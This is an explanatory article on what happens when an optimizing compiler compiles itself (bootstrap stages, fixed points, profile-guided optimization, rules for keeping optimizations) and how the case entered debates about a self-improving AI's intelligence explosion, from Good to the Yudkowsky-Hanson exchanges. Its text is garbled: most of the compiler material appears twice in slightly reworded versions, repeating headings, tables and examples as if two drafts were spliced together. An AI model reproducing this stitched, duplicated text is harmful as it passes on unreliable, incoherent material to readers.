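# The self-optimizing compiler argument: one-time and compounding gains in self-improving programs

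## What happens when an optimizing compiler compiles itself?

The self-optimizing compiler argument concerns programs that improve themselves. A compiler translates the code people write into code a machine can run. Most compilers in serious use also optimize programs, rewriting them to run faster or take less memory. Since a compiler is itself a program, its developers commonly run it on its own code to get a faster copy. Running the faster copy on the same code adds nothing, because it produces the same program again. Writers on artificial intelligence have used this case as evidence against explosive self-improvement. How strong this evidence is depends on why the second run adds nothing.

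### What a compiler does

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust. A processor runs only machine code, a sequence of numbers that stand for small operations, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. The compiler translates source code into machine code.

There are usually many correct ways to translate the same line, and some of them run faster than others. Take a line that converts days into seconds:

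    seconds = days * (24 * 60 * 60)

A literal translation performs three multiplications every time the program reaches this line. Since 24 × 60 × 60 is always 86,400, an optimizing compiler does that arithmetic once, during translation, and emits machine code with a single multiplication by 86,400. If the line runs a million times, this saves two million multiplications. Compiler writers call this constant folding, and it is one of the simplest optimizations.

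An optimization can make a program faster, but it has to be behaviour-preserving, meaning that it leaves the program's output the same for every input.

The argument depends on distinguishing compile speed from code quality, since "a fast compiler" can refer to either. Compile speed is how fast the compiler itself runs, which determines how long the programmer waits for a translation. Code quality is how fast or compact the emitted programs are, which affects the people who later use those programs. A compiler that skips every optimization may finish in a second but emit slow code, while one that takes ten minutes may emit excellent code.

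Code quality depends on which optimizations are written into the compiler's source and how good they are. Compile speed also depends on the source, since optimizations take time to carry out, but it depends too on how well some other compiler translated that source into machine code. Two copies of the same compiler, one translated well and the other badly, will produce identical programs from the same input at different speeds.

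### Three builds of the same compiler

Suppose a team has an old compiler, A, that emits mediocre code, and has just written the source code, C, for a much better compiler. C is written in the language the new compiler compiles, so the new compiler can compile its own source to produce a new copy of itself. This is called self-compilation.

At this point C exists only as source code, so the team compiles it with A, the only compiler available. The result is a working compiler, stage 1. It contains all the new optimizations and emits good code, but it runs slowly because the code A produces is mediocre.

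Next the team runs stage 1 on C to produce stage 2, another copy of the new compiler. Both stages emit exactly the same code, since both follow the instructions in C, but stage 2 runs faster because an optimizing compiler translated it.

Then the team runs stage 2 on C and gets stage 3. Here are some invented numbers for how the stages perform on a test program:

| Compiler | How the team made it | Time to compile the test program | Time the compiled test program takes to run |
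|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | ran A on C | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stage 2 | ran stage 1 on C | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stage 3 | ran stage 2 on C | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

The last column stays at 10 seconds because it measures code quality, which the team determined when it wrote C. The compile time drops once, by 40 seconds, when the compiler is first optimized the way it already optimized other programs. This is a one-time gain because it doesn't make a further gain larger or easier to find.

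Stage 3 must equal stage 2 byte for byte if C is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Write S1(C) for the output of stage 1 when the team runs it on C, so that S2 = S1(C) and S3 = S2(C). A may be mediocre, but it is correct, so S1 behaves as C specifies. S1 is therefore a correct compiler too, and S2 also behaves as C specifies. Since S1 and S2 are translations of the same deterministic program, they must give the same output on every input, including C. Hence S1(C) = S2(C), which means that S2 = S3.

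By the same reasoning, stage 4 equals stage 3, and so does every later stage. Stage 2 is a fixed point, meaning that applying the process to it again returns the same program. Stage 1 generally isn't a fixed point, because A produced it, and A follows different instructions.

The proof holds regardless of how good the optimizations in C are, so a compiler that optimizes well reaches its fixed point at the same stage as one that optimizes poorly. The proof does require determinism, so it doesn't apply to a compiler that searches for improvements until a time limit runs out, since a faster copy would get further in its search.

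### The fixed point as a test

Compiler developers rely on this process daily, mostly to catch bugs. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a free compiler that much of the Linux world depends on, and its standard build on an ordinary machine follows the three stages above. A command named "compare" then checks stage 2 against stage 3. GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains that a working compiler "should produce the same object files regardless of how it itself was compiled" (object files are pieces of machine code that are later combined into a finished program).

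Stage 3 is built to check stage 2, not to produce a faster compiler. If their object files differ, stage 2 has usually compiled GCC incorrectly, and according to GCC's installation manual, users should treat the mismatch as a potentially serious bug. The manual also lists a few exceptions, systems on which the object files always appear different and the comparison is therefore meaningless.

The developers of rustc, the Rust compiler, work the same way. Rust's *Bootstrapping the Compiler* explains that they build stage 2, the version users download, to give the compiler "all the latest optimizations", and that stage 3 is an optional sanity check.

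GCC's build gives a hint of how slow a badly translated stage 1 is in practice. When the old compiler is also a version of GCC, the build by default compiles stage 1 without optimization, because stage 1 will be discarded. Toolybird (2021), in *[gcc] speed up the build (a lot!)*, asked the maintainers of the Linux distribution Arch to turn on optimization for stage 1, and put the saving at 20% of the total build time. The change would not improve the finished compiler. GCC's manual warns that if the old compiler has bugs, optimizing stage 1 raises the risk of miscompiling it.

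The Rust compiler, rustc, provides a cleaner measurement of how a compiler changes when a better compiler builds it. Its optimizer is LLVM, a large library of compiler components in C++. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (Kobzol, 2022) reports the effect of switching the compiler that builds LLVM from LLVM version 13 to version 14, which is close to self-compilation with a newer release. Peak memory use fell by 4.75% on average and by 12.34% at best, but compile speed hardly changed.

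### Gains from a compiler's own profile

Developers can use profile-guided optimization to get a faster compiler from the same source than plain self-compilation produces. Much of what slows a program down depends on how people use it. For example, when source code contains a choice between two paths, the machine code runs faster if the common path comes first, but the compiler can't determine from the source alone which path is common. Developers therefore build the program with counters inside it, run it on typical work, and save the counts as a profile. They then compile the program again, and the compiler uses the profile to decide how to arrange the code.

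A compiler's typical work is compiling programs, and the most readily available large program is the compiler itself. In a single run, GCC's "profiledbootstrap" build makes a stage 1 compiler, uses it to build a copy with counters, trains that copy by having it compile GCC again, and uses the resulting counts to build the release version.

Besides profiles, the measurements involve two other techniques. Link-time optimization (LTO) lets the compiler optimize across separately compiled files. BOLT uses a profile to rearrange finished machine code so that the next instruction is more often already in the processor's fast memory.

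The projects have published their own timings. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives a worked example for Clang, the project's C and C++ compiler, and *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) reports measurements on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor family. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* covers the Windows version of Clang. *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler* (Woerister, 2020) is the first careful test for rustc.

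| Compiler and source | Baseline | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.3 on x86 (GCC) | GCC without profile feedback | compiling C programs | about 7% faster with a profile |
| Clang 7, 48-core machine (LLVM) | plain build, 253.32 seconds | building Clang | 202.72 seconds with profile and LTO; 180.11 with BOLT added |
| Clang 7, same machine (LLVM) | profile and LTO, 136.06 seconds | building the database mysqld | 126.10 seconds with BOLT added |
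| Clang for Windows (Phoronix) | release without a profile | building Clang | 22% faster |
| Clang 20 on AArch64 (Yakubova and Meijer) | standard build | timed builds of LLVM and a set of test programs | 27% faster with profile, LTO and BOLT |
| rustc, one desktop machine (Woerister) | rustc without a profile | full builds of real-world Rust packages | 10–16% less time |

Some of these percentages measure the reduction in time, and others measure the increase in speed. For example, going from 253.32 to 202.72 seconds is 20% less time but 25% more speed. The GCC figure is more than twenty years old. It matches the result Honza (2002) reported to the GCC mailing list in *Announcing the basic-improvements and faster-compiler branches*: about 7% less time to compile a package of programming tools, with larger savings on C++.

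Still, recompiling an already self-compiled compiler using a profile of its own behaviour can cut its running time by perhaps another tenth to a third. That is worthwhile for a tool that programmers run all day. Woerister nearly gave up on it because the number of executed instructions had fallen by only about 5%, while the time to build rustc had almost tripled. Then he looked at elapsed time, reran the benchmarks with twenty repetitions to reduce noise, and found the 10–16% improvement. He suspected that the profile mostly improves the use of the processor's instruction cache, which an instruction count doesn't measure.

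A compiler that profiles itself repeatedly shouldn't keep getting faster. Its output now depends on both C and the profile, but the profile's counts record which paths the program takes on a given workload, and behaviour-preserving changes leave those paths alone. Training the improved compiler on the same workload therefore gives the same counts, apart from measurement noise. The same source and counts produce the same compiler, so the process stops at a new, better fixed point.

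The measurements fit this picture. BOLT saved just over 50 seconds when applied to a plain build of Clang 7, and the combination of profile and LTO also saved about 50. If each had independently cut the time by a fifth, using both would have brought the build down to about 162 seconds, but it took 180. The techniques partly removed the same waste, so the second one applied had less left to remove.

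Adding more training profiles also soon stops helping. Yakubova and Meijer found that earlier BOLT-optimized versions of Clang compiled the database SQLite 4% more slowly than the standard build. They guessed that this was because the compiler had been trained on LLVM's modern C++, while SQLite is written in plain C. Adding profiles from C programs gained a further 6% on Clang 19. On Clang 20, whose build already had a broader training set, the additional profiles made almost no difference.

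A compiler whose training data comes from compiling itself gains the most speed when compiling itself. BOLT cut the time to build Clang by 11%, but the time to build mysqld by only 7%. When LLVM's developers added a profile of the mysqld build to the training data, that build became a little over a second faster.

### Which optimizations pay for themselves

In the invented example above, stage 2 is faster than stage 1, but it may still be slower than the old compiler A. A attempts fewer optimizations, so it might compile the test program in 50 seconds, compared with 60 for stage 2. Every optimization a team adds to the compiler adds compile time for every program. Self-compilation recovers some of that time by improving the compiler's own machine code, but whether it recovers enough depends on the optimization.

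Vicky Markstein, who worked on compilers at IBM's Yorktown laboratory, turned this into a rule. In *Smallest Optimizer*, a message to a newsgroup for compiler writers, Briggs (1995) recalled her suggestion that a team should include an optimization only if adding it and recompiling the compiler with itself makes the compiler faster. To test an optimization, the team times the current compiler on some body of code. It then adds the optimization to the source and recompiles, producing a compiler that emits better code but runs more slowly. It recompiles the source with this new compiler, so that the compiler itself benefits from the optimization, and times the result on the same code. If the final compiler is at least as fast as the original, the optimization has improved the emitted code without slowing compilation.

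Suppose an optimization adds a fraction *c* to the compiler's work and, once applied to the compiler, cuts its running time by a fraction *g*. The old time *T* becomes *T*(1 + *c*)(1 − *g*), which is no larger than *T* when *g* is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). For example, if a hypothetical compiler takes 60 seconds to compile itself, an optimization that adds 5% more work raises the time to 63 seconds. If applying the optimization to the compiler then cuts its running time by 5%, the time falls to 59.85 seconds and the optimization is kept. If the cut is only 4%, the time is 60.48 seconds and the optimization is dropped.

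An optimization can sometimes compensate for the code it adds to the compiler. In a message quoted by Paul W. (2024), Douglas McIlroy remembered that when Dennis Ritchie added an optimization to his self-compiling compiler, the source grew but the compiled compiler might shrink. Paul W. added that an optimization can also compensate by simplifying a program early, which leaves less for the compiler's later phases to process.

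Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the language Pascal, followed nearly the same rule and judged a compiler by how long it took to compile itself. Franz, one of his students, describes in *Oberon* how Wirth replaced the sorted tree that held the compiler's table of names with a simple list. The students were horrified, since the tree was elegant and worked well. But a typical section of a program has too few names to make sorting worthwhile, and the change made the compiler smaller and faster.

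Briggs liked the metric but had three complaints. First, making a compiler able to optimize at all slows it down considerably, and a first optimization would struggle to make up the lost time alone. Second, optimizations interact, so a team that tries them one at a time may reject some that would have helped in combination. Third, the rule favors compilers that are good at compiling compilers. Vectorization, which performs one operation on many numbers at once, greatly speeds up much scientific code but barely helps a compiler, so Markstein's rule would reject it. I think this last complaint is the most damaging for anyone who wants a good general-purpose compiler.

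## What happens when an optimizing compiler compiles itself?

A compiler translates the code people write into code a machine can run. Most compilers in serious use also optimize, which means they rewrite a program so that it runs faster or takes less memory. Since a compiler is itself a program, its developers commonly run it on its own code to get a faster copy. Repeating the step with the faster copy gains nothing, because it produces the same program again. In the self-optimizing compiler argument, writers on artificial intelligence use this case as evidence against explosive self-improvement. How strong that evidence is depends on why the second run adds nothing.

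### What a compiler does

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust. A processor runs only machine code, a sequence of numbers that represent very small operations, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. The compiler translates source code into machine code.

There are usually many correct ways to translate the same line, and some of them run faster than others. Take a line that converts days into seconds:

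    seconds = days * (24 * 60 * 60)

A literal translation performs three multiplications every time the program reaches this line. Because 24 × 60 × 60 is always 86,400, an optimizing compiler does that arithmetic once, during translation, and emits machine code with a single multiplication by 86,400. If the line runs a million times, the processor skips two million multiplications. Compiler writers call this constant folding, and it is one of the simplest optimizations.

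The answer in seconds stays the same because an optimization has to be behaviour-preserving, meaning that it leaves the program's output the same for every input.

"A fast compiler" can mean two things, and the argument depends on distinguishing them. Compile speed is how fast the compiler itself runs, which determines how long the programmer waits. Code quality is how fast or compact the emitted programs are, which affects the people who later use them. A compiler that skips every optimization may finish in a second but emit slow code, while another may take ten minutes and emit excellent code.

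The quality of the code a compiler produces depends on which optimizations its source contains and how good they are. Compile speed also depends on the source, because optimizations take time to run, but it depends too on how well another compiler translated that source into machine code. Two copies of the same compiler, one translated well and the other badly, will turn the same program into identical code at different speeds.

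### Three builds of the same compiler

Suppose a team has an old compiler, A, that emits mediocre code, and has just written the source code, C, for a much better compiler. C is written in the language that the new compiler compiles, so the new compiler can process its own source. Running a compiler on its own source code to produce a new copy of itself is called self-compilation.

C is still only source code, and A is the only compiler available, so the team uses A to compile C. The result, stage 1, is a working compiler that contains all the new optimizations and emits good code. But it runs slowly, because it was compiled by A, which emits mediocre code.

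Next the team runs stage 1 on C to produce stage 2, another copy of the new compiler. Both stages follow the instructions in C, so they emit exactly the same code, but stage 2 runs faster because this time a good compiler translated C.

Then the team runs stage 2 on C and gets stage 3. Here are some invented numbers for how the stages perform on a test program:

| Compiler | How the team made it | Time to compile the test program | Time the compiled test program takes to run |
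|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | ran A on C | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stage 2 | ran stage 1 on C | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stage 3 | ran stage 2 on C | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

The 10 seconds in the last column never change because they measure code quality, which the team determined when it wrote C. The compile time drops once, by 40 seconds, when the new optimizations reach the compiler's own machine code. This is a one-time gain because it doesn't make further gains larger or easier to find.

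Stage 3 must equal stage 2 byte for byte if the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Write S1(C) for the output of stage 1 when the team runs it on C, so that S2 = S1(C) and S3 = S2(C). A is correct, even if mediocre, so S1 behaves as C prescribes. S1 is therefore a correct compiler too, and S2 also behaves as C prescribes. Since S1 and S2 are translations of the same deterministic program, they must agree on every input, including C. Hence S1(C) = S2(C), so S2 = S3.

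The same step shows that stage 4 equals stage 3, and so on for every later stage. Stage 2 is a fixed point, a program that the process returns unchanged. Stage 1 generally isn't, because A produced it and A follows different instructions.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of C's optimizations, so a compiler that optimizes well reaches its fixed point at the same stage as one that optimizes poorly. The proof does assume that C is deterministic, so it doesn't cover a compiler that searches for improvements until a time limit runs out, since a faster copy would get further in its search.

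### The fixed point as a test

Compiler developers routinely rely on this result, mostly to catch bugs. Much of the Linux world depends on GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, a free compiler whose standard build on an ordinary machine follows the three stages above. A command named "compare" then checks stage 2 against stage 3 because, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a working compiler "should produce the same object files regardless of how it itself was compiled" (object files are pieces of machine code not yet combined into a finished program).

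Stage 3 is built to check stage 2, not to get a faster compiler. If the object files from stages 2 and 3 differ, stage 2 has usually compiled GCC incorrectly, and GCC's developers ask users to investigate and report the mismatch as a potentially serious bug. On a few systems object files always look different, so the comparison is meaningless there.

The developers of rustc, the Rust compiler, work in much the same way. Rust's *Bootstrapping the Compiler* explains that they build stage 2, the version users download, to give the compiler "all the latest optimizations". Stage 3 is an optional sanity check.

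The GCC build gives some idea of how slow a badly translated stage 1 is in practice. When the old compiler is also a version of GCC, the build by default compiles stage 1 without optimization, because stage 1 is later discarded. Toolybird (2021), in *[gcc] speed up the build (a lot!)*, asked the maintainers of the Linux distribution Arch to turn on optimization for stage 1, and put the saving at 20% of the build time. The change would not improve the finished compiler.

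The Rust compiler, rustc, provides a cleaner measurement of how a better translator affects a compiler. Its optimizer is LLVM, a large library of compiler components in C++. Kobzol (2022), in *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code*, reports the effect of compiling LLVM with LLVM 14 instead of LLVM 13, which is close to self-compilation with a newer release. Peak memory use fell by 4.75% on average and by up to 12.34%, but compile speed hardly changed.

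### Gains from a compiler's own profile

Profile-guided optimization can produce a faster compiler from the same source than plain self-compilation does. Much of what slows a program down depends on how people use it. For example, when a program can take either of two paths, the machine code runs faster if its layout favours the more common one, but the source code alone doesn't show which one that is. Developers therefore build the program with counters in it, run it on typical work, and save the counts as a profile. They then compile the program again, and the compiler uses the profile to arrange the code.

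A compiler's typical work is compiling programs, and the handiest large program is the compiler itself. GCC's "profiledbootstrap" build automates the whole process. It builds a stage 1 compiler, uses that to build a copy with counters, trains the copy by having it compile GCC again, and uses the resulting counts to optimize the release version.

Along with profiles, the measurements cover link-time optimization (LTO) and a tool called BOLT. LTO optimizes across separately compiled files. BOLT uses a profile to rearrange finished machine code so that the next instruction is more often already in the processor's fast memory.

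The projects have published their own timings. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives a worked example for Clang, the project's C and C++ compiler, and *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) reports measurements on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor family. The news site Phoronix covered the Windows version of Clang in *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries*. *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler* (Woerister, 2020) reports a careful test of rustc.

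| Compiler and source | Baseline | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.3 on x86 (GCC) | GCC without profile feedback | compiling C programs | about 7% faster with a profile |
| Clang 7, 48-core machine (LLVM) | plain build, 253.32 seconds | building Clang | 202.72 seconds with profile and LTO; 180.11 with BOLT added |
| Clang 7, same machine (LLVM) | profile and LTO, 136.06 seconds | building the database mysqld | 126.10 seconds with BOLT added |
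| Clang for Windows (Phoronix) | release without a profile | building Clang | 22% faster |
| Clang 20 on AArch64 (Yakubova and Meijer) | standard build | timed builds of LLVM and a set of test programs | 27% faster with profile, LTO and BOLT |
| rustc, one desktop machine (Woerister) | rustc without a profile | full builds of real-world Rust packages | 10–16% less time |

Some of these percentages measure time saved, and others measure speed gained. Going from 253.32 to 202.72 seconds, for example, is 20% less time but 25% more speed. The GCC figure is more than twenty years old. It matches the result Honza (2002) reported to the GCC mailing list in *Announcing the basic-improvements and faster-compiler branches*, which was about 7% less time to compile a package of programming tools, with larger savings on C++.

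A conventionally built compiler can run in roughly 7% to 30% less time if its developers record how it behaves and add tools that use the record to optimize it. That is well worth having for a program that people run all day. Woerister nearly gave up on the method because it had cut the number of executed instructions by only about 5% while almost tripling the time to build rustc. He then looked at elapsed time, reran the benchmarks with twenty repetitions to reduce noise, and found the 10–16% reduction. He thought one plausible reason was better use of the processor's instruction cache, which an instruction count doesn't measure.

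A compiler shouldn't be able to keep getting faster by profiling itself again and again. Its output now depends on both C and the profile, but the profile's counts record which paths the program takes on a given workload, and behaviour-preserving changes don't alter those paths. Training the improved compiler on the same workload therefore produces the same counts, apart from measurement noise. The same source and the same counts give the same compiler, so the process stops at a new, better fixed point.

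The measurements are consistent with this. On a plain build of Clang 7, BOLT alone saves just over 50 seconds, and the combination of profile and LTO saves about 50, each roughly a fifth of the build time. If these savings were independent, using both would bring the build down to about 162 seconds. It took 180, so the techniques were partly removing the same waste.

The gains from more training also run out soon. Yakubova and Meijer found that BOLT made an earlier version of Clang 4% slower at compiling the database SQLite, and they guessed that a compiler trained on LLVM's modern C++ was poorly suited to SQLite's plain C. Adding profiles from C programs gained a further 6% on Clang 19, but made almost no difference on Clang 20, which was already built with a broader training set.

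A compiler optimized using a profile of its own build speeds up most when compiling itself. Optimizing Clang with BOLT cut the time it took to build Clang by 11%, but the time to build mysqld by only 7%. When LLVM's developers added a profile of the mysqld build to the training data, they saved a little over a second.

### Which optimizations pay for themselves

Stage 2 is faster than stage 1 but not necessarily faster than the old compiler A, a complication that the invented numbers above obscured. A attempts fewer optimizations, so it might compile the test program in 50 seconds against stage 2's 60. Every optimization that a team adds to the compiler adds some compile time, while self-compilation saves some by improving the compiler's own machine code. Whether the saving outweighs the added time depends on the optimization.

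Vicky Markstein, who worked on compilers at IBM's Yorktown laboratory, suggested that a team should include an optimization only if the compiler gets faster when compiled with it, as Briggs (1995) recalled in *Smallest Optimizer*, a message to a newsgroup for compiler writers. The team first times the present compiler on some code. It then adds the optimization to the source and recompiles, which produces a compiler that emits better code but runs more slowly. It recompiles again with this new compiler, so that the optimization is applied to the compiler itself, and times the result on the same code. If the final compiler is at least as fast as the original, the optimization has improved the emitted code with little or no increase in compile time.

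Suppose an optimization adds a fraction *c* to the compiler's work and, once the team has applied it to the compiler itself, cuts the compiler's running time by a fraction *g*. The running time changes from *T* to *T*(1 + *c*)(1 − *g*), which is no larger than *T* when *g* is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). For example, suppose a compiler takes 60 seconds, and an optimization that adds 5% more work raises this to 63 seconds. If applying the optimization to the compiler then cuts the running time by 5%, the compiler takes 59.85 seconds and the team keeps the optimization. If it cuts the time by only 4%, the compiler takes 60.48 seconds and the team drops the optimization.

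Some optimizations do make up for the code they add to the compiler. Paul W. (2024) quoted a message in which Douglas McIlroy recalled that when Dennis Ritchie added an optimization to his self-compiling compiler, the source grew, but the compiled compiler might shrink. Paul W. added that an optimization can also make up for its added code by simplifying a program early, which leaves the compiler's later phases less to process.

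Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the language Pascal, followed nearly the same rule and judged a compiler by how fast it compiled itself. Franz, one of his students, recounts in *Oberon* that Wirth replaced the sorted tree in which the compiler kept its table of names with a simple list. The students were horrified, since the tree was elegant and worked well. But a typical section of a program has too few names for sorting to save more time than it takes, and the change made the compiler smaller and faster.

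Briggs found the metric interesting but saw problems with it. Being able to optimize at all probably slows a compiler considerably, and a first optimization would have trouble making up for that alone. Optimizations also interact, so a team that tries them one at a time may reject some that would have helped in combination. The worst problem, for anyone who wants a general-purpose compiler, is that the rule favours compilers that are good at compiling compilers. Vectorization, which performs one operation on many numbers at once, speeds up a lot of scientific code but not compilers, so Markstein's rule would reject it. Wirth's approach had a similar drawback. Franz credits the Oberon compilers from Wirth's group with enormous advantages in compile speed over the manufacturers' own, but on newer processors their code quality fell short, mainly because they used a simpler method of assigning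 values to registers.

Both rules only sort optimizations that people have already thought of. Kobzol's 2022 account shows how much human work it takes to find and apply optimizations, even when the developers mostly left the compiler's source alone and changed only how they built it. One gain began when a colleague, moving the profiling setup to Windows, noticed that simultaneous runs of rustc were overwriting each other's profile. Using separate files reduced the number of instructions by 0.34% on average. BOLT crashed unpredictably on rustc's copy of LLVM from February onwards, and Kobzol retried it about once a month until LLVM 15 brought the fixes. He also discovered, to his disbelief, that the official build of rustc optimized each of its fifty-odd packages separately, although rustc had long offered its users link-time optimization (LTO), which works across packages. Every rebuild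 of rustc went without it until someone changed the settings. Rust's *Optimized build of the compiler* puts the gain from LTO on Linux at up to 10%.

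## How did the compiler become an argument about self-improving AI?

The dispute is over the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the mid-1960s. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Good alongside John von Neumann, who thought machines could build others more capable than themselves only above a critical size, below which the process degenerates.

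An optimizing compiler is an obvious test of whether applying a program to itself is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, because it improves programs and is itself a program. GCC has been able to optimize its own code for decades without causing one, so self-application alone is not enough.

### An aside on a mailing list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the earliest known statement of the compiler argument in half a sentence on 27 September 1998. He was writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, where he and the economist Robin Hanson were arguing about whether an AI that optimizes itself would speed up or slow down.

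Hanson asked Yudkowsky to picture an AI with a list of ideas for optimizing itself, and kept Yudkowsky's assumption that each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10% better. As the AI improves, it can carry out each idea faster, and perhaps evaluate it faster too. But a sensible AI tries the easiest and most promising ideas first, so later it has to go through more and more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort to carry out. Hanson saw no reason why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems, since nothing like that had happened with computer hardware.

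In *Re: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) was delighted with the objection and accepted much of it. He agreed that an AI at a fixed level of intelligence would find things easy at first and harder later. It would use up its potential within hours or get stuck in a run lasting centuries, and either way its programmers would have to add abilities. He thought the AI's progress depended on whether some of its tasks raised its intelligence. He wrote that running an optimizing compiler on an optimizing compiler "doesn't go to infinity". The key steps would probably be changes to the AI's fundamental architecture.

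He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms, by a lot at first and then by less and less. A climber who can't reach the next rung on the first try probably won't reach it on the second, and one who has failed four times will almost certainly fail sixteen times. The climber is then stuck until a human gives a boost. A compiler that keeps compiling itself is stuck in the same way, because its second attempt starts with no more optimizing ability than its first.

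Yudkowsky began the argument by conceding that optimization could not produce unlimited growth. He then moved the dispute to architecture, where he thought he was right.

Yudkowsky did allow an exception, writing that optimization was useless "except insofar as it frees up power for more intelligence". A message he had sent to the same list three weeks earlier suggests how large he thought this exception could be. *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) replied to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that a human-level AI would go straight on to become drastically superintelligent. Yudkowsky described an AI by its computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which raises its efficiency.

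Suppose the first crude AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then becomes as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence and can put the other 99% to new uses. An ordinary compiler has no such use for the time it saves by compiling itself, because running faster doesn't improve the code it produces.

In the same message, Yudkowsky distinguished self-optimizing from self-enhancing and applied the distinction to the brain. He admitted that the level of intelligence all humans roughly share might be a universal bottleneck where AIs would get stuck too, but he didn't think the brain was a fair test. In his account, genes produce an algorithm that optimizes itself and then wires up the brain according to an architecture the genes have already fixed. The brain optimizes itself without ever revising that architecture,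 whereas a self-enhancing AI would revise its own.

He therefore thought the AI would probably get stuck until it understood its own architecture, and would then improve in a "sharp snap upwards". He allowed that a seed AI, his term for an AI built to redesign itself, might also stay at the human level for a while if it had just the right amount of computing power, but for ten years at most.

### From a planned technology to the bottom of a scale

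A year later the self-optimizing compiler reappeared, this time as something to build. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out a series of technologies meant to lead to smarter-than-human AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. They included a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore, which people would develop together over several years.

At the stage he called "Self-optimizing compiler", AIs built on these would understand the logic of programs. They could translate one programming language into another and turn machine code back into readable, commented source code. An AI that could do this for any program could do it for its own, and so could understand and optimize itself.

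The compiler's main purpose was speed. Flare with all its features turned on would have been far too slow to write an AI in, but the self-optimizing compiler would make it run as fast as C++, so researchers could experiment more easily. The compiler would also let existing programs use chips with thousands of processors. Those chips might supply the computing power for a seed AI, although the plan didn't depend on that.

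The planned compiler would be much more capable than GCC, which applies the optimizations its developers wrote into it. The new compiler would understand a program's logic and write new code to do the same thing. Yudkowsky still didn't expect it to take off. He predicted "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some interesting new tricks, but not a wholly new design with a new purpose. He said the same of the next release of Aicore, in which the AI would help improve its own code. He thought takeoff required a program that could work on itself, but also a spark of creativity that might be missing.

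He had a similar worry about another part of the plan, a worldwide pool in which AIs would share useful rules and pieces of code. He wrote that all the easy wins might come in the first two days, with nothing interesting afterwards.

Yudkowsky told his readers that "veteran Singularitarians" would recognize the stage as Dan Clemmensen's "self-optimizing compiler", without citing a date or text. So Clemmensen probably had the idea first, but it's unclear from the credit whether he expected such a compiler to stall.

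Yudkowsky said that much of the plan soon became obsolete, and his next treatment of the subject used the compiler as an example of the most limited kind of self-improvement. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the development of self-improvement into four epochs. In the first, an AI has a limited set of rigid routines and applies them until it has exhausted every opportunity they can detect. He placed the optimizing compiler in this epoch because it makes many small changes to the machine code but "leaves the program constant".

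In the second epoch, the AI searches for improvements. It can find more with extra computing power, but the amount needed rises exponentially, and the kinds of improvement it can find remain limited. In the third, it can always see many possible improvements, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to notice new kinds. In the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to notice them. Even the fourth epoch falls short of Good's explosion, which would require an AI to keep making new improvements possible without help from its programmers.

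Yudkowsky also separated the improver from the material it works on. He called a process weakly self-improving if the improver stays roughly constant while additions to the material make further additions easier. His example is human culture, which grew exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, while human brains stayed essentially the same. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent.

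The compiler is hard to generalize from. Its ability to optimize stays constant when it compiles itself, but the human brain also stayed constant while culture grew, and culture didn't stop after one round. A constant improver stalls only if it also runs out of things to improve. The compiler runs out because its source code offers a fixed set of opportunities for optimization, and on the first pass its routines take all the ones they can recognize.

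The 2002 text is also more cautious than the 1998 messages. Yudkowsky warned that nobody could rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, and that an AI that started without substantial intelligence would permanently remain an optimizing compiler.

### The full statement, and a quarrel over who had it first

Yudkowsky set out the argument step by step in November 2008, in an essay for a long public debate with Hanson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The debaters used "foom" to mean a very fast intelligence explosion.

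Yudkowsky's essay argues against the idea that each round of self-compilation will give a better optimizer. He reasoned that a compiler has no information about what a program is for, so it can't improve which outputs the program produces from its inputs. The compiler's changes to itself therefore don't make it better at improving itself.

He then raised an objection to his own argument, a compiler that searches until its time is up. He worked out an example in which the gains still levelled off early, then discussed EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules but also stopped improving.

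The essay extended the argument to tools that people use. Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and set out to build tools for making better tools, hadn't taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make someone 10% better at various tasks, including some that involve computers, but a mouse doesn't design better mice. He added that the result would be different if every click raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

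Hanson found it hard to believe that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those using 1950 tools, especially at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky said he had meant only gains that go into making better tools, which can then be used to make better tools again. That is a much narrower quantity than productivity, and he had no measurement of it. Because the 10% for computers was a guess, the extension to human tools is weaker than the compiler case, where one can prove that a second run adds nothing.

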